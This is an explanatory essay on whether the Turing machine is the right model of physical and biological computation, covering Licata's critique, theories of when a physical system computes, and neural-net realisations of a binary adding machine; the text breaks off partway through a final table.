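# Is the Turing machine the right model of physical and biological computation?

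## What is a Turing machine, and what is the objection to using it as a model of nature?

A Turing machine is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols, one square at a time, on a tape that never runs out. The English mathematician Alan Turing described it in a paper of 1936–7, before modern electronic computers existed, to settle a question about the foundations of mathematics. It is now the standard reference point for what a computer can and cannot calculate. Many scientists and philosophers also use it as a model of how cells, brains and other physical systems respond to their surroundings.

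Researchers disagree about whether the Turing machine is a good model of nature. The Italian physicist Ignazio Licata argued in 2007 that it suits the analysis of information already in coded form, but is a poor fit for the adaptive processes of organisms and minds, which depend on where and when things happen. His argument depends on the exact definition of the machine and on a few theorems about it.

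### How the machine works

Turing was working on the *Entscheidungsproblem* (German for "decision problem"), the question of whether a general procedure can determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it follows from the rules of that logic. To prove that no such procedure exists, he needed an exact definition of "procedure". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, he arrived at one by analysing a person who calculates by hand. Such a person can take in only so many symbols at a glance, has a finite number of states of mind relevant to the task, alters only symbols that are in view, and shifts attention only a limited distance at a time. Turing broke this activity down into the simplest operations he could find.

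The resulting machine has a tape divided into squares. Each square holds exactly one symbol from a finite alphabet, and the blank counts as a symbol. A head rests on one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, which correspond to the clerk's states of mind. A rule table fixes what happens next. For each pair of a state and a symbol under the head, it lists the symbol to write, the move to make (one square left, one square right, or none) and the state to enter. In mathematical notation the table is a function

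δ: Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R, N} × Q,

where Q is the set of states, Σ is the alphabet, and L, R and N stand for left, right and no move. Tapes and heads only help the imagination. Mathematically, Q, Σ, δ and a starting state make up the whole machine.

A configuration consists of the tape's contents, the head's position and the machine's state at a given moment. Since the table has at most one entry for each combination of state and symbol, every configuration determines the next, and a computation is a sequence of configurations.

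A machine that adds 1 to a binary number needs two working states and a halting state. It uses the same method as ordinary arithmetic. To add 1 to 1099, we start at the right, change each 9 to 0 until we reach a smaller digit, and raise that digit by one, which gives 1100. In binary, the digit that changes to 0 is 1 instead of 9. The Find state moves the head to the right-hand end of the number, and the Carry state does the arithmetic. The symbol □ marks a blank.

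| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 0 | 0 | right | Find |
| Find | 1 | 1 | right | Find |
| Find | □ | □ | left | Carry |
| Carry | 1 | 0 | left | Carry |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | none | Halt |
| Carry | □ | 1 | none | Halt |

Here is the complete run on 1011, which is eleven in binary. Bold type shows the square under the head.

| Step | State | Tape | What happens next |
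|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Find | **1**011□ | Leave the 1, move right |
| 1 | Find | 1**0**11□ | Leave the 0, move right |
| 2 | Find | 10**1**1□ | Leave the 1, move right |
| 3 | Find | 101**1**□ | Leave the 1, move right |
| 4 | Find | 1011**□** | End found: move left, enter Carry |
| 5 | Carry | 101**1**□ | Change 1 to 0, move left |
| 6 | Carry | 10**1**0□ | Change 1 to 0, move left |
| 7 | Carry | 1**0**00□ | Change 0 to 1, enter Halt |
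| 8 | Halt | 1**1**00□ | Nothing: the machine has stopped |

The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve. The machine did not use the last rule in the table, which is for numbers such as 111, where the carry runs off the left-hand end and the result needs an extra digit. The same six rules work for a number of any length. If the number has n digits and ends in a run of k 1s, the machine takes n + k + 2 steps, so 1011 takes 4 + 2 + 2 = 8.

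A function on whole numbers or strings, such as adding 1, is Turing-computable if some Turing machine outputs its value for every input. The definition doesn't limit the number of steps or the length of the tape, so a function qualifies however long it takes to compute. Some Turing-computable functions would need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe.

### One machine that does the work of all the others

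A rule table is finite text, and Turing saw that he could write it on a tape. He numbered the states and symbols, then wrote state i as a D followed by i As and symbol j as a D followed by j Cs. If Carry is state 2, the digit 0 is symbol 1 and the digit 1 is symbol 2, the rule "in Carry, on a 1, write 0, move left, stay in Carry" becomes DAADCCDCLDAA. Replacing A by 1, C by 2, D by 3 and L by 4 gives the number 311322324311. With another digit to separate the rules, one very long whole number encodes the whole adding machine.

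This coding made possible the universal Turing machine, a single machine that can compute whatever any other Turing machine computes. One stretch of its tape holds the coded rules of the machine it imitates, and another holds that machine's successive configurations. The universal machine finds the current state and symbol in the latest configuration, searches the coded rules for the one that begins with that pair, writes out the next configuration accordingly, and repeats. It needs only to compare, mark and copy letters. Given the code of the adding machine and the input 1011, it would write out 1100, but it would take far more than eight steps. Modern digital computers are universal in the same sense, within the limits of their time and memory, so people can load a new program instead of building a new machine.

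The coding also shows that Turing machines are countable, because each has its own number. A set is countable if its members can be arranged in a list (first, second, third and so on) in which each member appears at some finite place. The functions on the whole numbers are not countable. Suppose f₁, f₂, f₃, … is a complete list of the functions that assign either 0 or 1 to every whole number. Define a function g by g(n) = 1 − fₙ(n). It differs from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2, and from each fₙ at n, so it is missing from the list, which therefore wasn't complete. There are more functions than machines, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that Turing machines can compute only a tiny portion of them.

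The best-known problem that Turing machines cannot solve is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given machine will eventually halt on a given input or run forever. If a machine H could determine this from the code of any machine and any input, we could use H to build another machine, D. D would take the code of a machine M, halt if M runs forever on its own code, and run forever if M halts on it. Given its own code, D would then halt exactly if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

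### Discrete, countable and syntactic

Critics of the Turing machine often call it discrete, countable and "syntactically defined". It is discrete because its squares, symbols, states and steps are all separate, with no symbol halfway between 0 and 1 and no moment between step 3 and step 4. Physicists usually describe a temperature or a chemical concentration as passing through every intermediate value when it changes. The machine is countable because each configuration it can reach from a finite input has a finite written description, so all of them could be put in a numbered list, which is impossible for the points on a line.

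"Syntactically defined" means that the rules depend on which symbol is under the head, not on what the symbol stands for. Dodig-Crnkovic (2011), in *Significance of Models of Computation, from Turing Model to Natural Computation*, traces this way of thinking to the mathematician David Hilbert, who treated formal reasoning as a game played with symbols according to their form. The adding machine works this way. In binary, 1011 is eleven. In another notation mathematicians use, a block of n + 1 strokes stands for the number n and a 0 separates one block from the next, so 1011 is the pair of numbers 0 and 1. The machine would go through the same eight steps in either case, because its table doesn't include the encoding, which is the rule by which physical marks stand for numbers.

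### The Church–Turing thesis and its physical relatives

Turing's definition matters outside logic because of the Church–Turing thesis, which is also named after the American logician Alonzo Church. The thesis is that anything one can calculate by following a finite list of explicit rules is Turing-computable. Nobody can prove this in the ordinary way, because the idea of calculating by following rules is informal, but the evidence for it is strong. No one has found a counterexample. Church, Kurt Gödel and Emil Post started from quite different definitions and arrived at the same class of functions. Changes to the machine, such as extra tapes or a two-dimensional tape, do not alter that class.

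This agreement is about what the various devices compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explicitly says that the thesis does not cover differences in how they compute it.

The Church–Turing thesis is about procedures and has no direct bearing on physics. Two other claims do, and writers sometimes confuse the three. The modest physical Church–Turing thesis is that any function someone can use a physical system to compute is Turing-computable. Using a system in this sense has conditions, several of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy spells out. The user must be able to set the input, read the output without error, repeat the run, and specify the function without reference to the device. The device must be possible to build and must not break down before it finishes. Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, proved a result of this kind in 1980 for discrete machines in which causes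 act locally.

The bold physical Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy, whether or not anyone could use the process to compute something. Suppose someone watches a lump of radioactive material and writes 1 for each second in which an atom decays and 0 for each second in which none does. If decay is truly random, as quantum mechanics suggests, then with probability one no Turing machine generates the resulting endless string, because Turing machines can generate only countably many of the uncountably many possible strings. This counts against strict versions of the bold thesis, which require a machine to reproduce everything a physical process does. It doesn't count against the modest thesis, because nobody can use the decays to look up the values of a function chosen beforehand.

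The word "simulate" also needs care because it has two senses. Computer scientists say that a universal machine simulates the adding machine when it gives the same output for each input. Meteorologists say that a program simulates a storm when it calculates an approximate description of what the storm does, and the bold thesis uses the word in this second sense. Such a simulation need not run at the same speed as its subject, have the same shape or produce the same physical effects. A computer can work out tomorrow's river levels in a minute without moving any water. A successful simulation also doesn't show that the river itself is computing, since computer models can describe rocks and planets too, and most people would hesitate to call those computers.

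### Licata's argument

Licata set out his objection to how minds are modelled in a 2007 preprint, *Physics and Logical openness in Cognitive Models*, later published as *Logical Openness in Cognitive Models* (2008). One tradition, which he associates with the artificial intelligence researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rules. Another, connectionism, uses networks of simple units loosely based on neurons. Licata objects that the symbolic tradition separates software from hardware and confines physics to the hardware. He places minds in a class of physical systems that amplify information, where a tiny fluctuation can set off new behaviour.

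He wants to keep symbolic models because he thinks they work well once a mental process has settled down and an observer has fixed it in a definite context, which he compares to studying cognition *in vitro*. He thinks networks work better while the process is still taking shape, or *in vivo*. His question about Turing machines follows from this distinction, and one can set out the argument as seven premises and a conclusion.

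1. The Turing machine is compatible with the known laws of physics. Licata cites Marvin Minsky, Robin Gandy, Martin Davis and Michael Arbib for this, and concedes it without reservation.
2. Compatibility with physics does not make it the only plausible model of computation, although people have too often assumed that it does.
3. Turing computation is discrete, countable and syntactically defined, and its definition leaves open how the processing unfolds in space and time.
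4. In biological and cognitive processes, the way the processing unfolds in space and time is essential.
5. Neural networks, cellular automata, genetic algorithms and fuzzy logic are all reducible to Turing machines in theory. But those who show the equivalence look at the work after it is finished, and ignore how the activity was distributed.
6. Neither theory nor experiment gives a reason to prefer a discrete description of a physical process to a continuous one, or the reverse, and neither is a mere approximation to the other.
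7. Organisms and minds bring forth new codes, meaning new ways of managing information that arise from their dealings with their environment.
8. Turing computation is therefore better suited to information that already has a code. Organisms and minds call for another model, which Licata names "natural or bio-morphic computation", and Turing computation may turn out to be a special case within a broader theory.

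The adding machine illustrates Licata's third premise. Its table does not specify how long a step lasts, or even whether all steps last equally long. The run from 1011 to 1100 would be the same whether a step took a nanosecond or a year, and whether neighbouring squares were a micrometre or a mile apart.

The fifth premise can be explained with a cellular automaton, a grid of identical cells that all update in step, each by the same rule applied to its near neighbours. If the grid has a million cells, the automaton updates all of them at once. A Turing machine has to visit the cells one after another, keeping the old values until it has worked out all the new ones, but it arrives at the same grid. To prove the two equivalent, a mathematician shows that the grids always match. The proof doesn't depend on whether the cells were updated together or one at a time, but Licata thinks this is exactly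 the information a biologist would want. He regards the automaton and the other tools on his list as having a different "vocation" from the Turing machine. Those other tools are genetic algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by variation and selection, and fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be true to a degree.

The conclusion rests on Licata's broad definition of computation as a mathematical relation between a set of inputs and a set of outputs. In his view, an observer chooses a model of computation by choosing the relation and the form of the inputs and outputs. An observer with different aims may reasonably choose a different model.

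For natural computation he draws on earlier work by the computer scientists Bruce MacLennan and Hava Siegelmann on continuous systems, and he contrasts it with Turing computation on these points:

| | Turing computation | Natural computation |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Discrete | Continuous, though a discrete version is always possible |
| Form of information | Symbols | "Images", meaning continuous patterns spread over space and time |
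| Noise | One wrong symbol can spoil the whole result | Always present, and a resource |
| End of the process | The machine has solved its problem | None: the system goes on adapting until it breaks down |
| Meaning | Rules fix it | It shifts by degrees with the system's behaviour and goals; the patterns are not symbols for anything |
| Codes | Already in place | Part of the system, reflecting its structure and its exchanges with the environment from moment to moment |

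Licata also writes that continuous systems have shown an ability to solve problems that are undecidable for Turing machines, such as the halting problem. That would be hypercomputation, which means computing a function that no Turing machine can compute. Nothing in the table requires hypercomputation. A model of continuous response in real time, for example, is a form of non-Turing computation, but it need not compute any function that a Turing machine can't.

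Licata's main argument also conflates two objections. The first is that the Turing machine leaves out space and time, and the second is that no model of its kind can account for the appearance of new codes. He moves from one to the other within a few lines, as if a process rich in spatial and temporal detail would therefore produce new codes.

Licata's own examples show that one can accept his claim about space and time and reject his claim about codes, or the other way round. Dissipative structures are patterns that form in a system because energy or matter flows through it, such as the rolling cells of liquid in a pan heated from below. These patterns clearly depend on distances and durations, yet Licata counts them as fully computable, since one can write down all the relations among the relevant variables and specify the exchanges with the environment as precisely as one likes. He takes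 the same view of a robot that learns its way around, so long as someone has a complete description of both the robot and its world. He holds that new codes also require logical openness, which means roughly that the form of a system's interaction with its environment changes with the system's own responses.

### Allies, and four meanings of "right model"

Others share Licata's dissatisfaction, though they do not all want the same thing. MacLennan, in *Super-Turing or Non-Turing?* (2009), argues that every model of computation has a "frame of relevance", a range of questions that it suits, and that real-time response, continuity, indeterminacy and parallelism belong to a different frame from Turing's. Dodig-Crnkovic holds that living systems compute through constant interaction with their surroundings, so the test of their computation is how well it responds, not whether it terminates. The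 mathematician S. Barry Cooper, in *What Makes a Computation Unconventional?* (2013), regards "disembodiment" as the most basic feature of Turing's model, but he denies in his subtitle that non-Turing computation exists, and he looks for the remedy in an extension of Turing's own mathematics. Jaeger, Noheda and van der Wiel, in *Toward a formal theory for computing machines made out of whatever physics* (2023), argue that engineers need a formal theory to guide them if they are to build computers systematically from unconventional physical effects.

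The question of whether the Turing machine is the right model can mean at least four things, and the example of a simple mechanical counter is enough to distinguish them. The counter is a row of wheels marked 0 and 1, geared so that when a wheel turns from 1 back to 0, it turns the wheel on its left by one place.

The question may be whether anyone can build the model, which here means a real device that carries out the adding machine's six rules. Or it may be whether the model gives the same outputs as the system. The adding machine agrees with the counter on every number that the counter has enough wheels to show.

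A third demand is that the model match the system's timing and resource use. The adding machine takes eight steps on 1011 and more on longer numbers, whereas the counter's gears turn its three right-hand wheels together. The last demand is that the model explain how the system works, so its parts and operations must match the ones that produce the behaviour. The counter has no head or rule table, and it never searches for the end of the number. Some recent criticism of the Turing machine concerns only this last demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2023 argument by Martin and colleagues that the Turing machine gives no satisfactory mechanistic explanation of interactive computation. The argument involves no claim to greater computing power.

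Licata concedes that the Turing machine is compatible with physics and that it can produce the same outputs as neural networks and the other tools in his fifth premise. His complaint about space and time concerns timing, resource use and explanation. His complaint about new codes goes further because, if it is sound, a Turing machine could not match even the outputs of natural systems.

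## When does a physical process count as a computation?

The definition of a Turing machine refers to states, symbols and rules, but not to voltages, wheels or molecules. It therefore doesn't determine which physical objects carry out the adding machine's six rules. Most people would say that a pocket calculator computes and a rock does not, but the mathematics alone can't justify that distinction. Justifying it also requires an account of implementation, which is the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation that makes the system count as carrying out the computation.

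Biologists need such an account too. The claim that a cell computes, whether as a Turing machine does or in some other way, has very little content unless some conditions would make it false.

### A rock that seems to run a program

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed what philosophers now call the simple mapping account. On this account, a physical system implements a computation if someone can label its physical states with the computation's states so that, if the computation goes from s₁ to s₂, a physical state labelled s₁ is always followed by one labelled s₂. One label can cover many physical states, because a quantity such as temperature has far more values than the computation has states.

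The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the simple mapping account to a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and then T+3. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so feeding its output back in as its next input makes it produce 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. If we label T and T+2 as 0, and T+1 and T+3 as 1, the rock goes through the same sequence. According to the account, the rock is therefore running a NOT gate with feedback.

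We can just as easily label T green, T+1 amber, T+2 red and T+3 green again, which makes the same rock on the same morning a traffic-light controller.

### Does everything compute everything?

Putnam generalised this trick in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. His argument applies to any ordinary object that is open to outside influences and so never returns to exactly the same condition. It also applies to any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed, finite number of states and no extendable memory. Putnam divides the object's history into as many slices as a run of the automaton has steps, then names each slice after the automaton's state at that step. If the automaton returns to an earlier state, he reuses the name. Under this naming, the object goes through the automaton's states in the right order.

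This works for automata without inputs or outputs. For those that have them, Putnam concluded only that an object that gives the right output for each input implements every automaton that gives those same outputs. Even this would be a problem for psychologists, who want to know which of several possible methods the brain uses to get from a question to an answer. If Putnam is right, the brain uses all of them.

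The American philosopher John Searle reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). Searle argues that a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody suggests making one out of pigeons. A computer needs only states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s, and cognitive scientists have suggested that trained pigeons could serve as one. By the same reasoning, almost anything could. Searle says that the wall behind him is running the word processor Wordstar, because somewhere in it a pattern of moving molecules has the same structure as the program.

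Searle thinks a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection is that syntax (the status of physical marks as symbols), unlike mass, is not a physical property. Something is a 0 only because an observer treats it as one. On this view, researchers could never discover that the brain is a digital computer the way they discovered that the heart is a pump.

### What if things had been different?

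The usual reply to Putnam is that his labels describe only what actually happened, whereas a real NOT gate would have turned a 1 into a 0 if it had been given a 1. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) makes the same point about multiplication. If one run of a device can be read as 3 × 3 = 9, the device multiplies only if other inputs would also have led to the right products. David Chalmers, the best-known defender of this reply, argues in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's argument fails but shows how badly the subject needs a theory of implementation.

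The rock fails this counterfactual test. At temperature T in the morning it warms to T+1, but at T in the evening it would probably cool, so the label 0 does not reliably lead to the label 1. The rock also fails a causal test, because the sun causes its warming, whereas a gate's present state causes its next one.

Chalmers also requires each part of the computation to correspond to a separate part of the object. This makes no difference to a NOT gate with a single digit. But the adding machine has many squares, and the rock's temperature is only one quantity, so the temperature cannot represent all of them.

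Critics have objected to these conditions in two ways. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim that doesn't depend on them. He argues that over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, which is the sequence of states the automaton actually goes through. Others reply that Putnam's method can satisfy the conditions too. If we can group physical states in any way at all, such as "T in the morning or T−3 under cloud", we can choose groups that fit both what happened and what would have happened in other circumstances.

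Recent work on artificial neural networks supports the second criticism. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) turns Chalmers's idea into a test that researchers can apply. They translate a network's internal values into the variables of a proposed algorithm, alter some of those values, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any translation is allowed, however complicated, a network counts as implementing every algorithm for the task it performs, under fairly weak assumptions.

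Language models with random settings, which had learned nothing, couldn't work out who receives something in a sentence. Yet with a sufficiently flexible translation, they scored 100% on the test for an algorithm that does this. As training went on, simpler translations were enough to pass.

Causal and counterfactual conditions therefore exclude the rock with its original labels, but they don't exclude every contrived relabelling. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that all these networks implement all these algorithms. They add that not every true claim of implementation explains a system in depth. Such a claim may be enough to explain one fixed behaviour, but researchers usually also want to predict how the system will handle untried inputs, and a translation that doesn't reflect how the system works is unlikely to help with that. Other philosophers would rather restrict the labels.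 Peter Godfrey-Smith, for example, requires states that share a label to be physically similar. The rock's labels break this rule, since T is closer to T+1 than to T+2.

### Parts with jobs to do

On the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computer is a mechanism whose parts have functions, as the stomach has the function of digesting food. The computer's function is to process something, such as strings of digits or a varying voltage, according to a rule. The rule depends only on differences within what the computer processes, not on the material, so a mechanical counter and an electronic one can carry out the same computation.

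No part of the rock has the function of alternating between 0 and 1, so the rock doesn't compute. It also can't malfunction. If a cloud passes over and the rock stays at T+1, nothing has gone wrong, but a calculator that gives 7 for 3 + 3 has malfunctioned. On Piccinini's mechanistic account, the calculator failed to compute the sum, whereas on the causal account it successfully computed some other function. However, the mechanistic account is only as objective as the functions it relies on. If an observer could assign functions to the parts of a wall at will, Searle's problem would return.

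Neal Anderson and Piccinini proposed a test in 2024 that does not mention functions. Their robust mapping account has three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

1. The system must have physical states corresponding to every value of every variable in the computation.
2. The physical changes must correspond to the computational changes.
3. Each physical state must reveal exactly as much about the course of the computation as its label does.

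The third condition excludes the rock. The label 0 shows only that a 1 comes next, but a thermometer reading of T+2 also shows that this is the second 0 of the morning. In contrast, the exact angle at which a counter's wheel stops does not show how many times the wheel has turned. Whoever labels the rock has to use the temperature to keep track of the sequence, and so supplies the order that the rock is supposed to have produced. Anderson and Piccinini argue that their conditions also meet the requirements of the earlier replies, including respect for causes and similarity among states with the same label.

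### Encode, run, decode

In *When does a physical system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013) approached the problem from engineering. They wanted a way to check claims that soap films, slime moulds and even stones were computers. They define computing as using a physical system to predict the result of an abstract calculation, the reverse of science, which uses a theory to predict what a physical system will do.

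Suppose someone wants to add the binary numbers 01 and 10. They encode the numbers as low and high voltages in two registers, the circuit changes the voltages according to the laws of physics, and they decode the final voltages as 11. If m is the input, C is the calculation and H is what the physics does, then the device must satisfy

decode(H(encode(m))) = C(m),

at least to within an acceptable error. This is not enough on its own. The users also need a well-tested theory of the device, so that they can trust it with sums whose answers they don't know. And they have to keep to the same encoding and decoding from one run to the next.

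The rock meets none of these requirements. Nobody can set it to a chosen input, and its labels come from someone who already knew that the sequence should be 0, 1, 0, 1, so they can't be used to predict anything. Horsman and colleagues are almost as strict about soap films, which are often said to find the shortest network connecting a set of pegs. A film can settle into a shape that is shorter than similar shapes but not the shortest possible, so the theory behind the claim is wrong.

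This account requires a user to do the encoding and decoding. The user need not be human or conscious, and could be another computer. Horsman and colleagues argue that this requirement doesn't make computation subjective, because it is a plain fact whether a student is using a calculator. They accept the odd consequence that if the user disappears before the decoding, the machine isn't computing, even though nothing inside it has changed. They compare the machine to a hieroglyphic inscription in the centuries when nobody could read hieroglyphs. On the mechanistic account, the machine is still computing, because its parts still have their functions.

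Dehghani and Caterina (2023), in *Physical Computing*, object that Horsman's group places no limits on how physical states may represent abstract ones, and so risks repeating Putnam's mistake. They use category theory, the mathematics of structures and the mappings between them, to require that representation respect the way processes combine, so two physical steps in succession must represent the two corresponding steps of the program. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) looks for the missing constraint in the object itself. A rock carries information in the weak sense that its condition results from the forces that have acted on it, but it lacks an organisation in which some physical features reliably hold abstract states and some processes preserve the steps between them.

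### Which computation does a natural system perform?

An engineer who builds a computer knows which voltage stands for 1, but nobody knows in advance which states of a cell or an ant colony stand for which values. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, call such systems non-constructed computers and offer a definition of computation that covers them.

They describe a physical system by a set X of states, a set T of times and a function f, where f(t, t′, x) is the state that the system reaches at time t′ if it is in state x at time t. A computation has the same form, with a set Y of computational states and a function g. An encoding φ assigns to each computational state y a group φ(y) of physical states, and no two groups overlap. The physical system emulates the computation if, for every y and every pair of times,

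f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y)).

Whenever the system starts in a physical state that stands for y, it ends in one that stands for what the computation turns y into.

In a simplified version of their chemical example, molecules of A and B join in pairs to make C, and the only times that matter are the start and the moment when no more pairs can form.

| Symbol | Meaning in the flask |
|---|---|
| X | All possible arrangements of the molecules |
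| f | The chemistry, which takes each arrangement to a later one |
| Y | Triples of whole numbers (a, b, c) |
| g | Turns (a, b, c) into (a − m, b − m, c + m), where m is the smaller of a and b |
| φ(a, b, c) | All arrangements with a molecules of A, b of B and c of C |

If one A and one B combine to form a C, a flask that starts with five As and three Bs ends with two As, no Bs and three Cs, wherever the molecules started. Someone who counts the Cs finds the smaller of 5 and 3, while someone who counts the leftover As finds how much 5 exceeds 3. More complex networks of reactions, in which some molecules block some reactions, can compute any Turing-computable function on whole numbers.

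The definition is stricter than Putnam's because it covers every state in a group and every pair of times. The rock fails with its original labels, since a rock at T in the evening doesn't reach a state labelled 1. Some mathematically designed fluid flows also fail, although mathematicians have called them Turing-complete. In these flows, a particle enters a certain region if and only if a given Turing machine halts. Wolpert and Korbel point out that this doesn't give the machine's output or the steps leading to it.

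An encoding can still be contrived so that it does the computing itself. If someone works out the smaller number beforehand and puts that many Cs in the flask, the flask has computed nothing. Wolpert and Korbel therefore suggest limiting how much work the encoding and decoding may involve, for example by requiring that a Turing machine could do each in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This limit would also be a reasonable response to the neural network result, where extremely complicated translations did the computing.

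Even with such a limit, a system usually emulates many computations. Wolpert and Korbel show that a system that can act as a universal Turing machine also emulates each particular Turing machine, because one can consider only the starting states that contain that machine's program. They therefore ask for the set of all computations that a system emulates, and leave open how to choose one as *the* computation.

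The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that simultaneous implementation of this kind is also a problem for Chalmers. For example, suppose a logic gate's output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high stands for 1, the gate computes AND, giving 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high stands for 0, the same gate computes OR, giving 0 only when both inputs are 0.

Searle is therefore partly right. The gate's voltages alone do not determine whether it computes AND or OR. But how its output voltage depends on its input voltages is a physical fact, and no observer can make a wall behave that way by describing it differently.

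### What "already coded" means

These accounts make precise Licata's remark that Turing computation suits information that already has a code. In Wolpert and Korbel's notation, a Turing machine's rule table supplies g, the steps of the computation, but not φ, which connects those steps to anything physical. Before the machine starts, something else has to divide the world's conditions into symbols and put the right ones on the tape, as the engineers and the user do for a laptop.

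Wolpert and Korbel note that the designers of analog computers, which work with continuously varying quantities, also decide in advance which physical variables stand for which quantities. In a differential analyser, an early machine for solving differential equations, the rotation of a shaft might represent the speed of a shell or the current in a cable, at a scale chosen by the operator. The same movement of a slide rule can add or multiply, depending on what the lengths represent. Sliding one ruler along another adds two lengths. The total length represents the sum of two numbers if each length is proportional to its number, and their product if each length is proportional to its number's logarithm.

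A Turing machine needs a finite alphabet, so its encoding has to sort continuous conditions into separate symbols. An analog machine also needs an encoding, but often only a scale, because it can take in a quantity without sorting it. This may make it a more convenient model of a cell that responds to a gradually rising concentration.

In living things, the encoding may have no designer. Honeybees that return from a good patch of flowers perform a "waggle dance" whose angle indicates the direction of the food, and other bees fly that way. Horsman and colleagues cite the dance as a genuine case of encoding and decoding that biologists accepted only after long debate. No human supplied the code, so researchers had to discover it by comparing the dances with where the bees went afterwards. An exact description of the dancer's movements, whether in symbols or in continuous quantities, would not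 have been enough.

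## Can a Turing machine be built within the laws of physics?

Licata concedes that the Turing machine is "absolutely compatible with the known laws of physics". He could mean that physics allows someone to build one, or that physics permits nothing more powerful. Neither claim implies the other, because a universe might allow both Turing machines and stronger devices, or it might be too small and noisy for Turing machines and still contain nothing stronger.

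Licata's concession requires only that physics permits Turing machines. Of the four works he cites, Gandy's 1980 paper is mainly about whether anything could be more powerful than a Turing machine. The other three are textbooks with less physics than a reader would expect from the citation.

### What the textbooks say about physical machines

The American computer scientist Marvin Minsky discusses finite automata in the opening pages of *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967), quoted in Shores's *The Abstract Machines of Computation Theory* (2009). He divides time into separate moments, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, "between which nothing happens". He also requires a delay of at least one moment between a part's input and its output, because no signal can physically cross from one place to another instantly.

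His other reason is logical. If a NOT gate receives its own output as input with no delay, its output has to be 1 when it is 0 and 0 when it is 1. With a delay of one moment, the output alternates between 0 and 1.

The delay brings one very general physical fact into the model. Minsky leaves out most others, and he admits that models in which position, momentum and friction vary smoothly would be more realistic. He avoids them because they are much harder to work with, whereas he can describe a finite automaton completely and exactly. That is a good mathematical reason to study discrete machines, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one.

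In the preface to *Computation*, Minsky (1967) relates machines to one another by their logic and "not by geometric or energetic properties", because the equations for a real machine would be hopeless to solve. He expected later theorists to "back off a little from this simplification". Licata's third premise, that Turing computation leaves open how the processing unfolds in space and time, is therefore close to what Minsky, one of Licata's sources, wrote forty years earlier.

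Martin Davis's *Computability and Unsolvability* (1958), which Licata cites in its 1982 reissue, has even less to do with physics. De Mol, Matiyasevich and colleagues explain in *Martin Davis* (2025) that Davis, an American logician, based the book on Emil Post's version of the Turing machine, in which each step rewrites part of a string of symbols. For example, if the adding machine is in the Carry state with its head on the last digit of 1011, we can write this as 101C1, with C just before the digit under the head. The next step replaces 1C1 with C10, which gives 10C10. This version has no head or tape, only rules for replacing symbols.

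In the preface he quotes in his foreword to Sommaruga and Strahm's collection *Turing's Revolution* (2015), Davis wrote that universal Turing machines confirm the belief that people can build a single all-purpose digital computer, subject to limits of time and memory. In 1951, soon after teaching a course on Turing machines, he learned to program an early electronic computer, the ORDVAC, and saw that programming the two was the same craft. This practical experience is good evidence that people can build machines very like Turing's, but Davis does not derive that conclusion from the laws of physics.

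Davis is also cautious about whether physics permits anything stronger than a Turing machine. Svozil's *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* quotes him asking how we could ever exclude the possibility that someone, perhaps a visitor from another planet, will hand us a device that computes a noncomputable function. Davis later became a severe critic of hypercomputation, but in 1958 he evidently did not think that mathematics alone could rule it out.

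### A Turing machine with neurons for its rules

*Brains, Machines, and Mathematics* (Arbib, 1987), a textbook first published in 1964, begins with nets of idealised neurons, relates them to finite automata, and reaches Turing machines several chapters later. The neurons come from a model by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts (1943). Each neuron either fires or stays silent at each tick of a common clock. It fires if the number of pulses reaching it meets its threshold. A pulse takes one tick to travel from one neuron to the next. Some connections instead prevent a neuron from firing.

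Even a few such neurons can distinguish between sequences of past inputs. McCulloch and Pitts designed a net to reproduce an illusion in which a brief touch of something cold feels hot. One tick of cold followed by none makes the "heat" neuron fire, and two ticks of cold in a row make the "cold" neuron fire.

A net of N neurons has at most 2ᴺ patterns of firing and silence. Its present pattern and its inputs determine the next pattern, so the net is a finite automaton. Conversely, according to *Minsky's neural automata*, Minsky proved in his 1967 book that every finite automaton can be simulated by some neural net.

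The adding machine's rule table has six rows, and a net of six neurons, one for each row, can carry it out. A scanner above the tape sends a pulse along one of three lines, depending on whether the square holds a 0, a 1 or a blank. Each neuron has a threshold of two, so it fires when a pulse from the scanner arrives together with a pulse from a neuron that leads into its state. Motors then write and move as the table requires, finishing before the next tick.

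| Neuron | Needs a pulse from one of these | And a scanner pulse for | Effect on the tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find-0 | Start button, Find-0, Find-1 | 0 | Leave the 0, move right |
| Find-1 | Start button, Find-0, Find-1 | 1 | Leave the 1, move right |
| Find-□ | Start button, Find-0, Find-1 | □ | Leave the blank, move left |
| Carry-1 | Find-□, Carry-1 | 1 | Write 0, move left |
| Carry-0 | Find-□, Carry-1 | 0 | Write 1, stay |
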